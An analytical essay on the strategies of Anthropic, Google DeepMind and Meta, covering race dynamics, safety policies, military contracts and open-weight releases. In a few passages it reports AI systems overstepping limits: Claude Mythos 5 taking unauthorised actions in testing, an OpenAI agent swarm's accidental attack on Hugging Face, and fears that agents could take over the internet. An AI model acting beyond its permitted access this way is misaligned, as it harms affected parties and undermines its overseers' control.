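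This history is also a warning, because helping to build the bomb first gave Szilard very little say over what happened to it. Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators learned this in late 1944. Szilard's petition for restraint never reached President Truman.

### The case for a safety lab at the frontier

Anthropic's thesis, as Dubach summarises it in *Two Anthropics*, is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier, so those labs have to be there. Amodei adds that a halt is infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first. But even if someone would have built powerful AI eventually, a strong new competitor can make it arrive sooner.

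Anthropic also holds that useful safety research requires the most capable models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also don't work on small models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles, so it has to be capable enough to judge well. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them can show it convincingly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that tackling alignment with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

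This is a good argument for having access to frontier models, but less clearly a good argument for building them. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access, without having had to found a lab. But they see only what a lab lets them see, and someone at the company still has to put the fixes into the product.

Frontier models are expensive, so Anthropic sells access to Claude, its family of models. In Amodei's account, commercial success also brings influence, because a leading company can "pull others upward with more force". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, Matuschak finds the case unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees will all gain from going faster, and that a claim that they will resist needs a proper justification.

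Amodei calls the influence he hopes Anthropic will have on rivals the "race to the top". It works largely through hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the 2024 interview, he said it didn't matter who won as long as everyone copied everyone else's good practices.

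Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, dismissed this in 2025 as lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed that only Anthropic could build AI safely. The thesis doesn't depend on that claim, but it does require Anthropic to be safer than whoever would otherwise lead, and its example to do more to improve rivals than its competition does to hurry them.

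In 2023 Anthropic said that making advanced AI safe might prove easy, hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, the company would gather the evidence and warn the world so that development could stop. But Anthropic also warned that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. The company may therefore recognize the danger too late for its plan to work.

### A worked example

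An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if Anthropic leads, and that entering the race gives Anthropic a 30% chance of leading. If it stays out, a rival leads and the risk is 20%. If it enters and nothing else changes, the risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, which is 3 percentage points lower. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry, which adds some risk whoever leads. Entry therefore lowers the total risk only if the faster race adds less than 3 points.

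That margin changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Risk after entry, before added racing | Added racing that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3 points |
| Anthropic is only slightly safer than rivals (18%, not 10%) | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| Rivals copy Anthropic, which cuts their risk from 20% to 18% | 15.6% | 4.4 points |
| Anthropic has a 50% chance of leading | 15% | 5 points |

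Critics doubt the 10-point gap because companies under the same competitive pressure may end up behaving alike. They also think Anthropic intensified the race a great deal. Defenders can reply that the race was already under way, so one more competitor added little to it, and that the margin widens when rivals copy Anthropic.

Anthropic's early conduct supports the defenders. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting kept the company's contribution to the race small, and may have meant giving up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. The same defence is harder to make now. According to The Next Web, Claude Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when Anthropic released it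 in June 2026, and a leading model puts pressure on rivals to catch up.

Another weakness of the calculation is that every founder can choose numbers that flatter their own company. Suppose three companies each believe they are the safe one, and each adds 2 percentage points of risk by racing. Each company passes the test by its own estimates. But if only one is right about itself, total risk is 17% plus 6 points, or 23%, and the world would have been better off if none had entered.

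### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published these commitments in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the harm they could do and required stronger safeguards at each level. Level 3 addressed the risk of people misusing a model, and level 4 added the risk from the model itself. Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold if it could not be confident the model was safe.

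OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. In 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks. These changes are the best evidence for the race to the top, although rivals had their own reasons to look responsible. But Amodei said in 2024 that for some dangers, it doesn't help if three out of five companies are safe and the other two are not. He added that nobody could trust companies to follow voluntary plans on their own, though he liked to think Anthropic would.

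In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to stop. Semafor reports that it replaced the fixed trigger for stopping with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Futurism, Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

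That may well be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. A pledge to stop matters most when rivals keep going, and the revision dropped the pledge for that case. It also reversed Anthropic's founding thesis, because the company now cited the careless companies it had meant to improve as a reason to loosen its own commitments.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the race they complain about. He said it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic's record on this is better than most. Amodei said in 2024 that it had been positive about SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were staunchly against it.

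Amodei had also cited the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the board, as a check on the policy. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that the Trust's members choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and that large majorities of shareholders can change the arrangement. The Trust did not prevent the February revision, which a board member publicly defended. The trustees may have agreed with the revision, but the episode does not show that they can hold management to a promise it no longer wants to keep.

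### The Pentagon's terms

At about the same time, Anthropic stuck to a different commitment, insisting on assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, barred the company from Pentagon business and designated it a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic sued. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still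 stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's founding argument implies that it should have taken the contract on the government's terms, if military AI is coming anyway and a careful supplier is better than a careless one. OpenAI did step in, and Altman announced a deal for it to do classified work. Anthropic's leaders evidently either think some uses are wrong even if others would allow them, or valued setting an example by refusing more than they valued the contract.

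The refusal had commercial benefits too. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily. To Vima describes an internal brand strategy that casts Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and standing up to the Pentagon fit that strategy. Still, a company interested only in profit would have been very unlikely to choose a legal fight with its own government in the year it planned to sell shares. Kahn (2026) attributes the conflict to a decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*.

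### Calls to slow down and calls to leave

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. On 5 June it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown among frontier labs, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. In the paper, Anthropic said it would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* singles out this condition. The condition follows from Anthropic's thesis, because a company that pauses alone loses the lead that gives it influence, but it also lets any single rival prevent the slowdown.

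Anthropic did act alone after two incidents it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during testing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning. As with OpenAI's pause that summer, doing nothing would also have hurt the company.

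In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Anthropic's case for building at the frontier depends most on how much safer it is than its competitors. If it is not much safer than OpenAI, its presence there does little good, and speeding up the race even slightly makes things worse overall. Coxon's criticism carries more weight than the same criticism from a competitor because he worked at Anthropic.

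The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, and he and Coxon seem to disagree more about whether the company reduces the danger than about whether the danger is serious.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded staff at all the frontier labs to leave. Amodei's own account of the race to the top gives Bengio's advice some force, even if the labs would build the same systems with fewer people inside to object. If labs improve because they compete for conscientious researchers, those researchers have the most power when they are willing to refuse to work there. Labs can easily absorb one resignation,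 but a large number could change what they must offer to keep their staff.

By then Amodei was himself calling for a slowdown, citing in the September essay AI's growing ability to build its successors and OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet. He asked every frontier company to act as though the incident had been its own, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in mid-November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026), the kind of imitation Amodei's theory predicts.

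### The share offering, the delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fortune estimated could be worth nearly $80 billion. That weakens the suspicion that they are motivated by money. But the new shareholders have made no such pledge, and the company they bought into is closer to a market company than the one in Amodei's 2020 memo.

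Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from advancing the models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic had also held back some releases until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one frontier model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

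A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay did not affect products already on sale, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. Investors either did not think the delay would cost the company much or had other reasons to buy.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which is no longer a remote concern at the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

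A fixed wait slows development little when each generation takes months, but more as generations get shorter. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping to develop its successor, there could be at most 26 generations a year, however fast the research became. Amodei's proposed legislation would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, allowing only four to six. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the shorter 14-day wait to pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

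## Google DeepMind: solve intelligence, then use it for science

In 2010 Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to British venture capitalists with a two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "People were quite confused," he recalled at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The plan meant building AGI, then applying it mainly to science and medicine. Neither step involved a product, so DeepMind needed a backer who would pay for years of research without demanding one. Google did so from 2014. The founders also wanted a say in how the results were used, but they lost most of that influence.

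### Chess, games and the brain

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who started designing video games professionally at 16, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*. One of his early games, Theme Park, made pioneering use of AI in a simulation, and Fast Company Middle East reports that players reached results its makers hadn't known were possible. He later earned a doctorate in neuroscience. His research showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also lost the ability to imagine new scenes.

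At Stanford he described all of this as preparation for AI. He said chess taught him to break an ambitious plan into manageable steps, game studios taught him to run large engineering projects, and the brain was a source of ideas for algorithms. Each of these interests does appear in DeepMind's early work, although people often make their careers sound more planned in hindsight. He said he chose AI over physics, his favorite subject at school, because there were too many big questions for one lifetime and he wanted to build a tool that would help the experts in every field.

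His co-founder Shane Legg was more alarmed about AI, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he called it his number one risk for the century. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a lab could pursue intelligence by building one program and measuring how well it does at many different tasks.

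### Games as a training ground

Games suited this approach because they have clear scores and a program can safely play them millions of times. DeepMind began with Pong, then moved on to other Atari games from the 1970s. Its program, DQN, received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, not the ball's position. It used deep learning to find patterns in the pixels and reinforcement learning to learn which moves raised the score. For months the program lost 21–0, and Hassabis wondered whether he had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

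Go was harder for computers than chess. Chess programs of the 1990s combined handwritten rules with a brute-force search through possible moves, but this approach fails in Go, where every piece is worth the same and good players judge positions by pattern and intuition. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves deserved attention and concentrated its search on those. In Seoul in 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using strategies that professionals had never found. Hassabis had been waiting for an AI system to produce a new idea before he applied the technology to science. He says the lab started its protein project, AlphaFold, as soon as the team got back from the match.

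DeepMind also kept working on games, and in 2019 its AlphaStar system defeated a top professional at StarCraft II. Google DeepMind credits AlphaGo's successors with practical uses such as compressing YouTube videos, but these did not pay for the research. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it, which few investors would have tolerated.

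The approach also influenced which problems the lab took seriously. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can easily practise many times and its performance can be scored, and ordinary language offers neither condition. *DeepMind往事* (2026), a history on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that Hassabis undervalued language models while Sutskever bet on them at OpenAI. Hassabis doubted that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and that doubt put DeepMind at a disadvantage when a language model became the world's most popular AI product.

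### AlphaFold, the best case for the strategy

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. After about 50 years of work, laboratories had put about 150,000 structures into the main public database, while biologists knew of about 200 million proteins. Most people thought it would take another 10 to 20 years to collect enough data for machine learning.

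Hassabis saw protein folding as a puzzle like Go, with far too many possible shapes to check and perhaps a learnable way to narrow them down. The comparison is loose, since AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, predicts a structure fairly directly rather than searching through many candidates, and it uses evidence from related proteins. In a 2020 competition on structures the entrants had not seen, it had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

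AlphaFold takes seconds per protein, so DeepMind ran it on nearly every known protein. It published the results with the European Bioinformatics Institute in a free database, which grew in 2022 to more than 200 million structures, over 1,300 for every structure in the older database. Each prediction comes with confidence estimates for its parts, which matter because many proteins have regions that AlphaFold cannot predict confidently. Hassabis says three million researchers use the system. He and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

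Hassabis thinks the database would have been hugely valuable to Google as a private asset, but he argues that one organisation could have explored only a small fraction of its uses. DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold on public data, so he felt it owed biologists something in return. He says Google's executives readily agreed to give the database away. Google probably gave up less than this suggests, though. An academic group led by David Baker published a similar tool, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, the month the database opened, so the value of keeping AlphaFold secret would have fallen quickly. Alphabet could also still profit from the structures it had given away, through Isomorphic Labs, a company it founded later that year to design drugs with such methods and which Hassabis still runs.

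AlphaFold is excellent evidence that patient, expensive research on a well-chosen problem can succeed. It is weaker evidence for DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence first and then use it for science, because DeepMind achieved this major scientific result before solving intelligence, using a specialised system that does little besides predict protein structures.

### The terms of the sale to Google

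Hassabis expected the final stages of AGI research to resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory where scientists from many countries work together, with scientists and world leaders governing the work. A start-up constantly raising money could not offer that kind of governance. Huxiu reports that DeepMind gave up nearly half its shares for its first $2.3 million, which came from Thiel, and that Hassabis grew tired of proving the company's worth to each new set of investors.

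Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to the review. Accounts of the price Google paid range from $400 million to $650 million. Although Hassabis still became rich, taking the lower offer is good evidence that he cared more about the research than the money.

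The founders also set three conditions, according to *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan:

- an independent board would oversee the ethics of the technology;
- nobody would use it for military purposes or surveillance;
- the lab would keep a large degree of autonomy.

The ethics board met once, and Google never published its members' names. Google's general AI principles later took its place. The founders had little power to object because they no longer owned the company.

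DeepMind's leaders spent several years trying to secure a legal right to the autonomy they had been promised. Xinzhiyuan describes a $5 billion plan to separate from Alphabet, to which LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion. DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders would each have held three of the nine board seats, so the outsiders would have settled any dispute between the other two. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks ended in 2021.

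### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis had sought a ban on military use as a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, yet he co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles. In it, he argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition.

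He may have changed his mind as the rivalry between countries grew. But he also headed a subsidiary and could hardly have criticized his employer's policy in public, so the post is weak evidence of what he believed.

In April 2026, Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the lab, resigned after months of arguing against the deal internally. Staff in London started a union drive in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

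OpenAI, xAI and others accepted terms similar to those accepted by Google, DeepMind's parent, while Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost its Pentagon business. Google earned far more from other products than Anthropic did, so it could more easily have afforded to lose this contract, but it also had a wider range of government business to protect.

### ChatGPT, the merger and the pace of Gemini

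Semafor writes that DeepMind worked separately within Google for years. That ended after ChatGPT launched. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, then rushed out its own chatbot, Bard. An error at Bard's launch contributed to a fall of more than $100 billion in the company's market value.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. He had not wanted a race, but his temperament suited him to one. Geoffrey Hinton called him the most competitive person he'd ever met, according to *Book Review*, a review of the same biography in the newsletter Millicosm. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that Hassabis had once secretly built a hedge fund inside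 DeepMind to beat the investor Jim Simons.

Hassabis ran the merged lab with "strike teams", a method he had learned in the games industry. Researchers who had been following their own interests now worked on shared code towards a defined result. Within two and a half years, Gemini ranked above OpenAI's models on benchmarks, and in late 2025 OpenAI declared a code red of its own.

Google then fell behind again. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, but still had not done so in August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding while it defended its search traffic and tried to beat OpenAI at chat. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Jumper left for Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold veterans moved there.

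When Hassabis stepped back on 5 August, Google said he had chosen to focus on science and long-term strategy. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, interprets the change as a transfer of power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters. Google disputes that interpretation and says the lab will keep its research autonomy. But Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

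Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third overall on its index, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), it had ranked Carbon first on the same index, although only selected users could try that model.

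The new management isn't necessarily responsible for these results. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the reshuffle, and Constantin reports that Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for about a year. But the pace shows how far the lab has moved from Hassabis's original vision, in which scientists would solve the big problems before the public saw the technology.

### What is left of science first

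The lab still does a lot of science. In May 2026 it grouped several research tools under the name Gemini for Science. They include AI Co-Scientist, which helps researchers form hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Says We Are on the Foothills of the Singularity*. Both rely on large language models, so work on Gemini can now serve scientists as well as Google's customers. This approach is closer to the original plan than AlphaFold was, because the lab is building a general system first and then applying it to science.

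Using the same model for products and science also makes it harder to tell whether the company is following its mission. When DeepMind spent years on Go or proteins, outsiders could see that it had put research ahead of products. If one model writes advertising copy and proposes experiments, Google can describe almost any spending on it as spending on science.

DeepMind has become more guarded about publishing its research. In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without releasing its code. After scientists protested, the companies released the code and weights six months later, but restricted the weights to non-commercial academic use. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Because this rule delays commercially valuable papers, it looks designed mainly to protect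 Google's position. Secrecy about methods may still be sensible if AGI is dangerous, and Hassabis had complained about open-source AI as early as 2016.

Hassabis speaks of the change with some regret. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold. In his August 2026 note to staff, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that improving human health should be AI's first use. He plans to pursue the health work largely through Isomorphic, a separate company. He also wrote in the note that Google was in an "incredibly strong position" as a business.

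Those who think Google preserved DeepMind's mission can point out that it covered the lab's losses, supplied computing power and agreed to give AlphaFold away. OpenAI and Anthropic need excellent models to sell, whereas Google's search, cloud and chip businesses can support research even when Gemini falls behind. Mallaby adds that DeepMind always meant to solve AGI and then use it. According to Zhao in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！*, Mallaby thinks the first part is basically done, so it is logical for Hassabis to turn to AGI's effects on society.

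Others think the sale ended the mission. VandeHei writes that the sale "suffocated" Hassabis, and a former Google executive quoted by Xinzhiyuan says DeepMind has lost its independence and become an ordinary business unit. On this view, Google funded pure research while it cost little relative to search profits, then redirected the researchers once a rival threatened those profits.

The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the original belief. One part was that AI should be used for science. Google's money sustained that work, and without it there might have been no AlphaFold. The other part, that careful scientists would decide how people used AGI, has been much less successful. It began to fail before ChatGPT, when the ethics board lapsed and Google rejected the plan for a separate board, so competition from OpenAI cannot fully explain the failure.

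Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis stepped back. He is starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research, with Alphabet among its founding investors. Dean said that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). DeepMind's leaders had asked Google for much the same freedom for years.

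## Meta: from open weights to closed models and partly back

Hassabis hoped that careful scientists would guide AGI. He turned down an offer for DeepMind from Zuckerberg, who says nobody should have that much control. From 2023 to 2025, Meta gave away the weights of its leading language models. In April 2026 it kept the weights of its best model private, and since August it has released the weights of smaller or older models while selling access to the strongest ones. Zuckerberg has defended all of these policies as ways to give more people access to AI, so his belief in wide access alone cannot explain why Meta changed course.

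### Four reasons to give models away

Meta's oldest reason for openness came from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013. He ran the lab much like a university department, and its researchers published their papers and code. PyTorch, the lab's toolkit for building neural networks, became a standard across the industry. Openness also helped Meta hire academics who wanted to keep publishing. LeCun thought fears of an AI takeover were badly exaggerated, so he saw little danger in openness.

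Zuckerberg also named Apple's platform as a major reason for his support of open AI, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*. Meta's apps reach most people through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and in 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Meta expected this to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor again if AI became the next platform. But this is mainly a reason for Meta to own a good model, and a closed one would do almost as much to keep it from depending on OpenAI or Google. Openness helps indirectly, by attracting developers whose tools and improvements keep Meta's model competitive.

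Zuckerberg also feared that a few companies would control AI. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would prevent this and spread the technology's benefits. His argument applies to Meta's power as much as to OpenAI's.

He also wrote in the letter that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing Llama did not hurt its revenue "like it does for closed providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and free models could even help the company. Outside developers make Llama cheaper to run, and Meta can use their improvements in its own apps. Free models also make it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices. As a precedent, Zuckerberg cited Meta's publication of its server and data centre designs, which Meta said saved it billions of dollars once suppliers standardised on them.

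In 2024 all four reasons favored the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from that decision which of them mattered. Changes in Meta's situation affect each reason differently. The research culture depends on the people LeCun hired. The worry about Apple goes away once Meta has any strong model, and the business reason weakens as soon as Meta starts selling access. Only the fear of concentrated power gives Meta a reason to publish its best weights when doing so is expensive.

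### Llama, from 2023 to 2025

Meta's main language-model releases were:

| Date | Model | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | 7 to 65 billion | Weights for approved researchers, non-commercial use only |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Open weights; commercial use with restrictions |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Open weights; similar restrictions |
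| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 to 405 billion | Open weights; looser rules on using its outputs |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | 109 and 400 billion | Open weights with restrictions |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | – | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Open weights; Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | – | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Open weights; Muse Model License |

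Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not undo the leak.

Anyone could download Llama 2, and businesses could use it freely unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. That limit affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors. According to Entrepreneur, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it.

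Llama 3.1 performed nearly as well as the best closed models, and for the first time Meta let developers use a Llama model's outputs to improve other models. Doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a powerful free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). In April 2024, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities had changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible.

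A year later, Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed its largest version.

### A warning, then a closed model

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves slowly and that superintelligence was in sight. He still wanted to bring it to everyone, but he expected it to raise new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote "Bye bye open source" in response.

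Meta had just recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to VentureBeat. It put its new Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. LeCun left later that year to start his own company. So the people most attached to publishing had lost influence, even if Zuckerberg's beliefs had not changed.

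The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta built it for its own apps, with features such as a shopping assistant, and let a few partners try it in their own software through an API. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said only that it hoped to "open-source future versions". Muse Spark scored 52 on one widely used index, while the two Llama 4 models scored 18 and 13, according to Dora's *What Is Muse Spark?*, a post on a software vendor's blog. A year of progress across the industry explains part of that gap, but Meta now had a model that people might pay for.

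Meta began selling access that summer. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim that version 1.1, released on 9 July, beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning. The model directory Sim lists prices starting at $1.25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $4.25 per million output tokens. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had argued for openness partly on the grounds that Meta did not sell access to its models.

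### Open again, but not at the frontier

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it trained by distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that the model came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. These terms were freer than those of any Llama model.

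The same day, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models" now that the Superintelligence Labs were operating. Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta also planned to open, was then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan. By the time an open version of Spark came out two months later, Meta had better models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October, Meta introduced its two most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers could use them only through Meta's API and coding tool.

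Muse Spark Open followed three days later. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it together. Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework.

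In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with that extra training. He rates it the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but weaker than the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both released that summer. On traditional benchmarks, he ranks the closed Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

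He also criticises the licence. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may train other models on those outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on distillation and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

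Wang has since said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). On 10 November, LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* still listed only Glimmer and Spark Open as open-weight Muse models.

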